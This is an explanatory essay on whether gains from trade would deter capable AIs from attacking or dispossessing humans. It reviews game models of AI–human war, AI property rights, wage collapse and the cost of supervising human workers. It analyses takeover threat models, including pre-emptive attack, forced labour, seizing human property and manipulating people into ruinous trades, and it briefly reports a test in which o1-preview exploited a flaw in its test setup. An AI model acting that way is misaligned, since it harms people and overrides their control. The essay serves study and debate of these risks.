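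Oddly, the model also leaves a player who attacks with only the total in the table, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that had earned 5,001 over 1,667 rounds of trade would end with 5,000 if it then attacked. In reality, it would keep the computers it had bought and could seize whatever people had gained from the same trades.

The result of the short game in the article's appendix depends on the rule that an attacker does not keep its earlier earnings. Three rounds of honest trade bring each side 12, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 10, so Salib and Goldstein find that both sides trade to the end. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Past trade would then not deter an attack, and the AI would have to compare what it could still earn with what it could take. The 0.9994 threshold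 still holds after this correction, because it is already based on comparing future trade with the spoils of an attack.

### How much suspicion trade can survive

A patient AI might still attack out of fear. If people are about to attack, an AI that keeps trading gets nothing, while one that fights gets 1,000. War therefore remains an equilibrium even when AIs have rights, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same.

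The argument is that the higher payoff from trade would attract both sides, and that people could show they intend to trade by granting AIs rights. It favors granting rights early, while AI is still weak. People could easily keep a weak AI under control, so giving up some of that control would be good evidence of their intentions.

Judging by the paper's numbers, trade has to be worth a good deal more than attack to keep the peace. If future trade is worth 5,001, an AI that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack by people does better to attack first. If trade is worth 6,000, the AI can tolerate a chance of one in two, and if it is worth 10,000, five in six. Trade worth barely more than attack therefore offers hardly any safety, since even slight suspicion would be enough to start a war.

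The model treats all of humanity as one player, but companies make their own decisions, so people may also find it hard to avoid suspicion. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets the benefits of shutting down its AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A single company could therefore start a war that most people would have wanted to avoid. AI rights would help if they made such a shutdown illegal and the law was enforced.

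### When the AI would win easily

Salib and Goldstein give both sides the same payoffs, which suits a contest between near equals. They mention that people's greater resources might change the numbers at first. With a far more capable AI, the imbalance would favour the AI, which would lose less by fighting and so might attack on weaker evidence that people were about to. Suppose it got 4,800 from a war in which people fought back, instead of 1,000. Even if trade were worth 10,000, it would do better to attack once it thought an attack by people was slightly more likely than not. With the original payoff of 1,000, it would do better to attack only if it put that chance above 83%.

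Salib and Goldstein reply that war would remain damaging to both sides for longer than people think. In their example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% of the original total. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both, though a stronger AI could demand more. People who were losing could also destroy what the AI wanted, as retreating armies burn crops. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over.

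To avoid the costs of conquest, an AI would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful and worked too quickly for anyone to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI could become this powerful, and that the incentives they propose would then fail. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that powerful, they write, humans will die whether or not those AIs get rights.

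They also use Smith's point about opportunity costs to argue that the gains from trade can grow with the AI's abilities. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many, and that gives people a vaccine formula in exchange for looking after its servers. The better it became at finding primes, the more of them it would miss for each hour it spent on maintenance. They accept that the incentive to trade disappears if the AI has no opportunity costs, or if it is short of something people need to live, such as energy.

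The argument works if the AI improves mainly at the task it specialises in. In the designs-and-repairs example, an AI that becomes ten times faster at designs alone gives up 100 designs for each repair it does itself, instead of 10, so hiring a person is worth much more to it. But if it becomes ten times faster at both jobs, buying a repair for 4 designs still saves it only 6, while an hour of computing time seized from people would yield 10,000 designs instead of 1,000. General improvement, which is what "far more capable" usually means, can therefore make theft more attractive relative to trade.

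Conquest also need not end human work. Salib and Goldstein argue that war destroys the gains from trade by killing the workers, but their definition of an attack includes taking away people's power while leaving them alive. The AI could then keep the spoils and put the survivors to work, like the dictator in the variant of Ricardo's example.

Forced workers have little reason to make an effort, which counts against conquest. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes this point about AIs held in servitude by people, and it would apply equally to people held by an AI. But the essay also observes that forced labour can last a long time because it enriches a small, concentrated group, even when society as a whole loses by it. A single AI that collected all the proceeds might accept this inefficiency.

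Rights could also make an eventual war worse. An AI that earns money might buy enough computing power that it no longer needs peace. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the war. They admit that people might have had some chance in the earlier war and would have none in the later one. Their answer also assumes that people and AIs without rights start in a prisoner's dilemma, though they acknowledge it could be a stag hunt from the beginning. In that case peace might be possible without rights, and the wealth that rights bring would be a danger.

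### Would AIs need to respect people's property?

Salib and Goldstein's argument holds only while people have something to sell. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a form of protection that might last even after people's work is no longer wanted. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares people in a world of vastly more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in, who need the locals to respect their property even if nobody there wants their labour. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on what they own if the machines keep the peace with them using the same law they use among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advises people to live intermingled with AIs, so that alliances based on shared interests include both.

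Matthew Barnett makes a related case for compromise in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), where he proposes letting AIs that want independence own themselves and enter into contracts. He argues that an AI will hide its goals if it expects people to shut it down for having the wrong ones, but has a reason to negotiate openly if it can pursue its goals legally. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), he distinguishes this autonomy from welfare protections, which often treat AIs as passive recipients of care.

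None of this yet explains why powerful AIs would obey a law that protects people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay responding to Hanson, sets out the problem. At first glance, an AI that can steal property will do so if the property, less the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything its owner would produce with it. By that test, AIs would steal from retirees, who own property but produce little with it.

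Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that stealing would also damage the AIs' own security. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi's main answer is that this would destroy trust in property everywhere. People in the other states would wonder who was next and would stop investing.

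AIs that owned property would face the same problem if they robbed people. Each would have to consider whether the others might rob it too, even if people no longer did any useful work. Assadi says this is one of two differences from Salib and Goldstein, whose argument depends on AIs wanting human labour. The other is that Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, while Assadi expects companies that had to pay their AIs wages to try harder to build ones that would willingly repay the cost of their training.

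Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, because it would have nobody to fear. This could happen if AIs rapidly improved their own software without needing more chips, which Assadi considers 5–10% likely. The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly, but Assadi doubts they could, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Finally, AIs might agree that only AIs can own property. Assadi thinks alliances are at least as likely to include both people and AIs, unless people give AIs a common cause by keeping them enslaved.

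*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could consistently respect each other's property while taking people's. It points out that nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs would have a strong motive to take people's property, because otherwise most of the Earth's resources would stay with people who could not defend them.

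The supplement adds that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly build another AI that both sides trusted. Either would reassure them that an AI that stole from humans would not also steal from other AIs. People could not join such arrangements, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

The United States before the Civil War shows that a rule of this kind can last among people. White Americans had secure property and working courts, and those courts enforced slavery. Slaveholders did not generally conclude that they might be enslaved next, because the law determined who could be enslaved by race, and they knew they were exempt.

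In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Jan Kulveit (2026) raises a more basic problem. Economists usually take secure property for granted, but a property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or a company. It is worth something only if the state can detect violations and is willing to use force against them. Kulveit concludes that assuming stable property also means assuming something about who holds power. Assadi's argument therefore holds only if AIs want people's entries left alone even when AIs run the databases and the police.

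Whether AIs would object to a seizure of human property depends on what they would conclude from it. If they concluded that the weak lose their property, older and less capable AIs would have good reason to object, as would any AI that expects newer models to overtake it. No AI would need to worry if they concluded that only humans lose their property. That conclusion seems easier to sustain, because people and AIs are so plainly different.

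If humans and AIs lived intermingled, as Hanson advises, it would be harder to seize people's property without also hurting some AIs. AIs that had lent money to people and held shares in the same companies would lose money even if they took no part in the seizure. This would give some of them a direct reason to object, though the AIs that took the property could compensate them from the proceeds and keep the rest.

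## The case that people's land and energy would be worth more than their work

Salib and Goldstein's model gives both sides the same gain from every round of honest trade, but it leaves out the resources people use to stay alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes those resources central to his case against relying on trade. He argues that an AI that didn't care about people might get more of what it wanted from their land and sunlight than from anything they could sell it.

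### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big* (2024) responds to people who want AI to advance faster and who had argued that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over.

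Yudkowsky imagines trying to earn the $77 instead, by selling Arnault a cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it, he would buy it from whoever sold it most cheaply. Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage, but he says its arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing", that is, that the less productive workers are there regardless and nobody has another use for what they eat. Without that assumption, an indifferent AI would leave people their sunlight only if they could make more from it, in goods the AI wanted, than the AI could make itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

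The sacrifice is this small only for an AI that has already spread around the Sun. An AI still confined to Earth could use only the sunlight that falls there, and people farm much of the best land. Sparing them would mean giving up a large share of its possible income, though at that stage it might also be too weak to take the land.

An AI might also be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training AIs to solve harder problems makes them more tenacious, and cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test equipment, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. This is weak evidence that an AI would want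 all the energy it could get, since the model was only finishing the task it had been set. Competition is a stronger argument, because one AI that wants enough energy could use up the sunlight even if the others want little.

### When a worker is worth the upkeep

Yudkowsky's comparison applies to any worker whose keeper cares only about output. Such a keeper benefits from keeping the worker only if the worker produces more than the resources used for upkeep would produce in their best other use. A person can produce less than that and still have a comparative advantage, as the designs-and-repairs example shows.

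Suppose the AI is short of energy. Yudkowsky puts the power a human body needs at 100 watts, which comes to about 70,000 kilowatt-hours over 80 years. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours, so feeding them for life takes about 1 kilowatt-hour per hour worked. In an hour, the person does one repair, which would take the AI 36 seconds. An AI that draws 100 kilowatts would use the same 1 kilowatt-hour on the repair. If it draws more than 100 kilowatts, it saves energy by keeping the person. But if it draws only 50 kilowatts, it could do the repair with half the person's energy and make 10 designs with the rest.

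Now suppose that the 100-kilowatt AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs without drawing more power. The person keeps the comparative advantage in repairs, but the AI now needs only a tenth of a kilowatt-hour per repair, while the person still needs a full kilowatt-hour. So AI progress can make the resources a person needs to live worth more than their work, even if it doesn't change who has the comparative advantage.

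These figures understate the energy needed to support a person, because crops turn only a small part of sunlight into food, and people also need homes and heating. But the comparison matters only if the AI can use the energy, so Smith's argument still holds while all the AI's chips are already in use.

The economic historian Gregory Clark described the same test for horses. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, quote his remark that there was always a wage at which Britain's horses could have kept their jobs, but that it did not pay for their feed, let alone for breeding new ones. The difference between feeding workers and replacing them would matter for people too. A working adult needs only about half a kilowatt-hour of food for each hour of work, because the energy used to raise them has already been spent and the AI may ignore their retirement. An AI that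 draws 75 kilowatts would therefore gain by feeding the workers it has, but lose by raising their replacements.

### Better trading partners

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also contains a passage that writers on AI safety still quote against the argument from comparative advantage. According to the survey, the idea that AIs would keep people around for the gains from trade assumes that AIs lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and trade with a better replacement. People already do something similar when they clear a forest to build homes. For the AI in the example, a better partner might be a repair robot that needs less energy than a human body.

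Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could lose a lot by getting rid of its human trading partners. But a commenter under Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI*, the November 2025 post that criticised Krier's tool, pointed out that the AI would bear that loss once and could use the freed energy more or less for ever. Salib and Goldstein's case for peace depends on the AI being patient, because the gains from trade build up slowly. If people's work is worth less than their upkeep, however, the losses from keeping them build up instead, and a patient AI has more reason than an impatient one to replace them.

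Lermen argues that people need oxygen and a tolerable temperature as well as food, and that the living world might be in the way of an AI that wanted to fill the planet with data centres and power stations. The AI's gains from trade with people would have to exceed the cost of keeping the whole planet habitable.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with Yudkowsky that trade may not save people but disagrees about why. Yudkowsky had written that Ricardo's law doesn't say Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The essay argues that it does, but that Europeans might have got even richer by taking the land, and that a conqueror can sometimes take the labour too. Ricardo's result doesn't cover people who cannot opt out, like the conquered Portuguese in the essay's example.

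Passing the upkeep test would therefore give an AI a reason to feed people, as farmers feed working animals, but not necessarily a reason to pay them more. The essay argues that if people could produce more from $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to do so. To be paid more than their upkeep, people would also have to be able to refuse to work.

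### Wages when AI can do all the work

Economists who model this future usually assume that people can refuse trades and that nobody robs them. They then work out what people would earn in a competitive market.

Restrepo's model assumes that people go on existing and supplying labour without eating, which is the assumption Yudkowsky objects to. It counts the energy that machines need as part of the stock of compute but does not subtract the energy that people need. Restrepo's proof that total wages rise therefore fails once people and machines compete for land or power.

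Korinek and Suh's model divides work into tasks of increasing complexity, which machines take over one after another. While enough tasks remain for people, labour is scarce compared with capital and wages stay high. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, labour is no longer scarce and wages collapse, possibly before machines can do everything. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. A fixed supply of resources such as land makes a fall in wages worse. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He argues that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

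The clearest account of how wages could fall below the cost of food comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its model makes output depend on four things:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and AI together), *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land would double output. But investment cannot create more land. As AIs and machines multiply, each worker has less land and adds less to output.

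This could lead to hunger. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and AI multiplies both labour and capital by a thousand, output grows about 500-fold and the wage halves. Better technology could make up for the lower wage, since *A* would only have to double. But land rents also rise about 500-fold, in line with output, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. A higher *A* doesn't change this, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. People who have to rent the land that grows their food could then be unable to eat, even if they could afford plenty of gadgets. Technology would help only if it let them grow their food on far less land.

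Barnett also expects technology to stop compensating eventually, because physics limits how far it can improve. Growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of people alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. When AIs can do the same work, the floor on wages is the cost of running an AI, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements, not outputs of the model, and they allow for regulations that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

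Workers do better in models where they are harder to replace. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), wages fall if AI is a strong substitute for human labour, but people can share widely in the gains if it complements them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical from mental work in Restrepo's model. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines often struggle with physical skills that people find easy. If automating some physical tasks stays costly enough, workers' share of income stays above zero however much compute there is. This is more hopeful than Restrepo's result, because even a small share of an economy that never stops growing could be a good living. But it depends on people keeping those tasks permanently, and an AI able to design better robots would have every reason to take them over.

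Forecasts for the next few years do not show a crash in wages. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% below what they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. In the long-run models, the damage to wages comes later, once machines can also do the other jobs or begin to compete with people for land.

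### What is scarce now

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Energy was only a small part of what AI data centres cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. For now, Smith seems to be right that people and AI mostly need different scarce resources.

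But the shortage of chips offers less protection than he hopes, because each job needs fewer and fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that took $1,300 worth of AI time would cost $100 a year later and less than $8 a year after that. Nobody would pay a person much more than the AI's price for identical work, so the most that person could earn would fall just as fast, even if every chip in the world were in use.

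Benchmarks are narrower than jobs, and the compute needed for a task cannot keep falling for ever. Restrepo assumes that it eventually settles at a fixed amount for each task. That amount greatly affects how many of the world's more than three billion workers the same hardware can replace. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at a time using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones.

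Electricity could become the next constraint. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects global electricity use to nearly double by 2050 and to grow faster than overall energy use, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use as much power as 800 one-gigawatt data centres at full capacity.

Data centre owners could afford an electricity shortage better than most people. If the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre spreads the $38 billion over five years and adds the $0.9 billion annual running cost, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Even if electricity made up the whole running cost and its price doubled, that total would rise by only about a tenth. A household or a fertiliser plant would struggle to absorb a doubling in the price of electricity. In a shortage, data centres could therefore outbid almost everyone else for electricity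 while chips were still their main expense.

### Plentiful energy and goodwill

Restrepo's hope that AI will help relieve these shortages is reasonable for energy. The 800 gigawatts that human bodies use is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

But how much energy is left for people depends on how fast AIs multiply as well as on the total supply. Barnett compares this to farming before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than technology improved and wages fell back to subsistence. AIs could multiply far faster than people did. Plentiful energy may keep food cheap for as long as new power stations outpace new data centres, which could be a long time. But it doesn't give AIs any reason to stop multiplying.

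An AI that valued people for themselves would have a reason to keep them alive, and Yudkowsky agrees that this would be enough. He says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but that whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on the size of his fortune. An AI that wanted people to live would need only a tiny share of the Sun's output to keep them alive. On the scale of Arnault's fortune, 800 gigawatts of that output is equivalent to less than a twentieth of a cent. If growing the food took a thousand times as much sunlight, the equivalent would still be less than 40 cents.

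Even faint goodwill might therefore save people where trade could not, though an AI with only faint goodwill might keep only a few thousand of them. Yudkowsky doesn't believe developers know how to give an AI this kind of concern. Barnett is more hopeful and thinks government welfare and charity could support people if developers succeed in making AIs that care about human well-being. On either view, people's survival would depend far more on what the AI wanted for them than on the work they could do.

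### Living on property instead of wages

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by a company that is trying to automate work, argues that wages could fall below subsistence while most people become much richer. They would live on investments, rent and government payments. The essay cites Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. It calculates that the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year if full automation raised GDP tenfold and tax revenue grew in proportion.

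The essay accepts that people who own almost nothing might fare badly, perhaps even starve, but considers this unlikely in rich democracies. These countries now spend 15 to 35% of GDP on social programmes, up from single-digit percentages in the early twentieth century. The essay concludes that rich people's political power must be limited, since they would presumably have stopped this increase if they could.

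Restrepo makes the argument more precisely in a footnote. Even if land and energy stay scarce and wages fall, he writes, the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. AI could not make people collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." The numbers used above for Barnett's model show how large the effect could be. When labour and capital grow a thousandfold but land stays scarce, the wage halves and a tenant can't buy food, while a landowner collects 500 times as much rent.

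This works only while AIs, and whoever controls them, respect people's ownership. Qatari citizens can live off other people's work because their own state runs the police, the courts and the pension system. Their position would be very different if the migrants ran those institutions. *Life after work* likewise predicts that redistribution will continue, based on evidence from a century in which every voter, taxpayer and soldier was a person. Barnett himself warned in his earlier essay that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that their wages might then be too low to live on.

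Scarcity also makes property harder to keep. An AI that rents land from a human would save the rent by taking the land. If rents rise 500-fold, the AI's gain from taking the land rises as much as the owner's rental income. An AI that left people's land alone when it was cheap might take it once land was what it needed most.

People could also lose their property without anyone stealing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a much smarter AI could trick people into a series of trades that respected their property rights but left them with almost nothing. It might manipulate them into bad decisions or sell them something addictive. It would not always need to cheat. Lermen notes that the more productive side can keep buying land until there is none left for the other. An owner who sells a farm at a fair price then has to live on the proceeds and buy food in a market where land keeps getting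 more expensive.

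## Whether human work is worth the cost of instructing and checking it

A person's work could be worth more than their upkeep and still not cover the overhead of instructing and checking them. As an AI gets faster, hiring a person saves it less time, but the overhead may not shrink as much.

### How much overhead a trade can bear

In the designs-and-repairs example, which uses illustrative figures, a repair takes the AI 36 seconds. A person will do the repair in exchange for at least one design, which takes the AI 3.6 seconds to produce. Hiring the person therefore saves the AI at most 32.4 seconds. If finding, instructing and checking the person takes the AI longer than that, it does better to do the repair itself.

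If the AI becomes *k* times faster at both jobs, the limit falls to 32.4/*k* seconds.

| AI time, in seconds | Original AI | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the repair itself | 36 | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| Paying a person one design | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| Most overhead the trade can bear | 32.4 | 3.24 | 0.0324 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every column. But if overhead takes 10 seconds of AI time per repair, the original AI still gains from the trade, while the AI that is ten times faster loses almost 7 seconds on every repair it buys.

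Trade therefore continues only if overhead shrinks about as fast as the time the AI needs to do the job itself. Some of it should, since an AI that does everything ten times faster can presumably write instructions ten times faster too. The AI also loses nothing by waiting for the person to finish, as long as it can do something else in the meantime. But the machines that a much better AI designs may take longer to explain. And if other work has to stop until the machine is running again, the AI loses most of an hour by leaving a 36-second job to a person, so people could do only the jobs that can wait.

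Mistakes may take up more of the AI's time than instructions do. If a human repair has a 1% chance of causing damage worth an hour of the AI's time, the average loss is 36 seconds per repair. This is more than the limit, so the trade isn't worthwhile even if instructing the person takes no time. However, only the extra risk compared with the AI's own work counts. If the AI would cause the same damage in 0.5% of its repairs, hiring the person adds an average loss of only 18 seconds.

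Checking can sometimes make the trade worthwhile. A 10-second check that catches nine out of ten faulty repairs before they do any harm would cut the expected time lost to the 1% risk from 36 seconds to 3.6. Including the check, the total would be 13.6 seconds, well below the limit.

The kind of damage matters as the AI improves. If a bad repair ruins 1,000 designs, an AI that is ten times faster can replace them in six minutes, so the average loss from the risk falls tenfold along with everything else. But if a bad repair cuts off the AI's power for an hour, the average loss is still 36 seconds, which is now more than ten times the limit. People would be worth hiring only if they caused such an outage in fewer than one repair in 1,100. A very fast AI might therefore still let people mend a garden fence but not work on its power supply.

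### Ants, mosquitoes and toddlers

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to small cracks or leaving people's kitchens when asked. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging, and that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for that price. Human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

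Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Nobody can tell an ant what to do or that it will be paid, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI can talk to people, so this main obstacle would not apply to trade between them.

The overhead of hiring ants is practically infinite. The overhead of hiring people is finite, but that doesn't put it below the threshold of 32.4 seconds, let alone 0.0324 seconds. Ants can also reach places that people can't. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that people will then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She doubts that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

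A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument about mosquitoes in 2025. If people could offer mosquitoes stored cattle or pig blood in return for never biting anyone, both species would gain. The commenter argued that this would be cheaper than eradicating them, which would be very hard and might damage the environment. A critic replied that people are getting close to being able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if they could trade. The commenter answered that better technology should make stored blood cheaper too, so the critic needed a reason to expect the cost of eradication to fall faster.

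Paying mosquitoes not to bite or ants to leave the kitchen would be an easy bargain to explain. Grace observes that "go over there and we won't kill you" needs no advanced concepts. But an AI would pay people to keep out of its way only if they were a nuisance, and such payments would not give them work.

Another critic objected to Grace's suggestion that ants could be spies, arguing that an ant could never find out whether China was building new submarines because it could not grasp the question even if it had a language. People might be just as unable to understand what a far more capable AI wanted from them, but many jobs don't seem to require that much understanding. A mechanic can replace a part without knowing what the machine is for, and plenty of employees have only a vague idea of their company's strategy. But when something unexpected happens, someone who doesn't understand the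 purpose of a repair may not notice that the instructions no longer fit, which makes costly mistakes more likely.

A commenter, also on LessWrong, compared human workers to a toddler who offers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients, and asked at what price anyone should accept. Most parents could cook the meal in less time than it would take to supervise the toddler and clean up, so the toddler's help has negative value.

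The same can happen in the designs-and-repairs example. If overhead and expected damage add up to more than 36 seconds, the AI would turn down a repair even if it were free. Lower wages therefore help little. Between 32.4 and 36 seconds, a person could keep the job only by accepting less than they could make alone, and above 36 seconds they would have to pay the AI to let them do the repair.

Another commenter replied, much as Smith does, that the AI's time might be worth far more elsewhere. But supervising the toddler also takes the AI's time, so a higher opportunity cost raises the savings and the overhead in the same proportion. The higher opportunity cost helps only if something whose time is worth less than the AI's can do the supervising.

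### AI that makes dealing cheaper

Some economists expect AI to reduce transaction costs dramatically. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a 2025 chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that these costs often consist of human labour that AI agents may be able to do for very little. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than time. For example, it could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half early.

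Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines personal AI agents striking bargains that nobody would bother with today. A delivery lorry's agent might pay a small "clean air fee" to drive down a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route if that were cheaper. Krier accepts that the costs of bargaining don't vanish, since some turn into computing costs, but suggests that work which now takes $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies to compute. Obadia (2026), in a thesis for a programme at ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, writes that AI is collapsing transaction costs.

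These writers mainly consider AI that acts for people in markets much like today's, and Shahidi and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside. They also warn that easier communication can backfire. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that picking the right person becomes harder. An AI looking for someone to do a repair could have the same problem.

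The main difficulty for trade between people and a far more capable AI is that the AI would compare the cost of a contract with the cost of doing the work itself. Suppose the cost of drafting a repair contract falls from the $10,000 a human lawyer would charge to pennies. If the AI could also do the repair itself for pennies, the cheaper contract wouldn't make the person any more attractive to hire.

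A better answer is for a powerful AI to leave the instructing and checking to a smaller model that uses far less computing power. Krier expects smaller, specialised models to do much of the work, because running a very general model for every task would be expensive. If the smaller model needs only a thousandth of the computing power, an hour of its supervision uses as much as the larger AI does in 3.6 seconds. The 32.4 seconds would then cover nine hours of supervision, more than enough for a one-hour repair.

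The AI could also pay people to supervise each other. Paying a second person to spend an hour checking the repair would take one more design, which the AI makes in 3.6 seconds. This part of the overhead is sure to shrink as the AI gets faster, because an AI that makes designs ten times faster can pay for the check in a tenth of the time. But the second person would need to understand the repair well enough to judge it.

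An AI can shift some overhead to the worker. RentAHuman is a website launched on the premise that AI agents could hire people for physical and online tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 listings there had come through software channels. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined how workers on the site had to prove they had finished a job. A listing can require them to reveal their location, post from a personal account or travel somewhere to photograph the result of a task they could otherwise have done remotely. If such proof took half an hour, the person in the example would want an extra half a design for it. Producing that would take the AI 1.8 seconds, which is worthwhile if the alternative is a 10-second check of its own. But a photograph may show only that a machine is running,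 not that the repair will last.

Bigger contracts also reduce transaction costs. *Diagon* (2026) is a simulated labour market in which AI agents hire each other for tasks such as querying data or writing function calls. Every decision about a contract uses computing power, whatever the contract is worth, and a contract for a single task is worth too little to cover it. The agents therefore have to trade similar tasks in batches.

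An AI could do the same with people by teaching them a job that they then repeat many times. Suppose teaching someone a type of repair takes 300 seconds of the AI's time. The original AI recovers that time after 10 repairs at the lowest price. An AI that is ten times faster needs 93 repairs if the teaching still takes as long, and one that is a thousand times faster needs about 9,260, which is more than five years' work at one repair an hour and 1,800 hours a year. Spreading the teaching over many repairs reduces only the instruction time per repair, and each repair still carries its own risk of damage.

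Using a small model as an intermediary also has limits. If the large AI becomes a thousand times faster and the small model doesn't, the nine hours of affordable supervision shrink to 32.4 seconds. If the small model improves too, it may learn to do the repair with a robot instead of supervising a person. Cheap supervision therefore protects human jobs only where a small model is much better at directing the work than at doing it. That may be true of physical work as long as capable robots are expensive, but it is hard to see why it would stay true of work on a computer.

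### What people add to a capable AI

Human work can be worth the cost of instructing and checking it only if it improves the result or frees the AI for something else. Experiments on human–AI teams mostly test whether it improves the result. The best-known summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

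The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding people caused a loss of 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%, while the two together reached 69%. An AI with the same accuracy at classifying birds helped people improve from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

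This is discouraging for people who hope to work with an AI that is better at everything, but it is not a fair test of comparative advantage. In Ricardo's example, each country specializes in a different good, whereas in more than 95% of these systems the person heard the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and these showed a small average gain that could easily have been chance.

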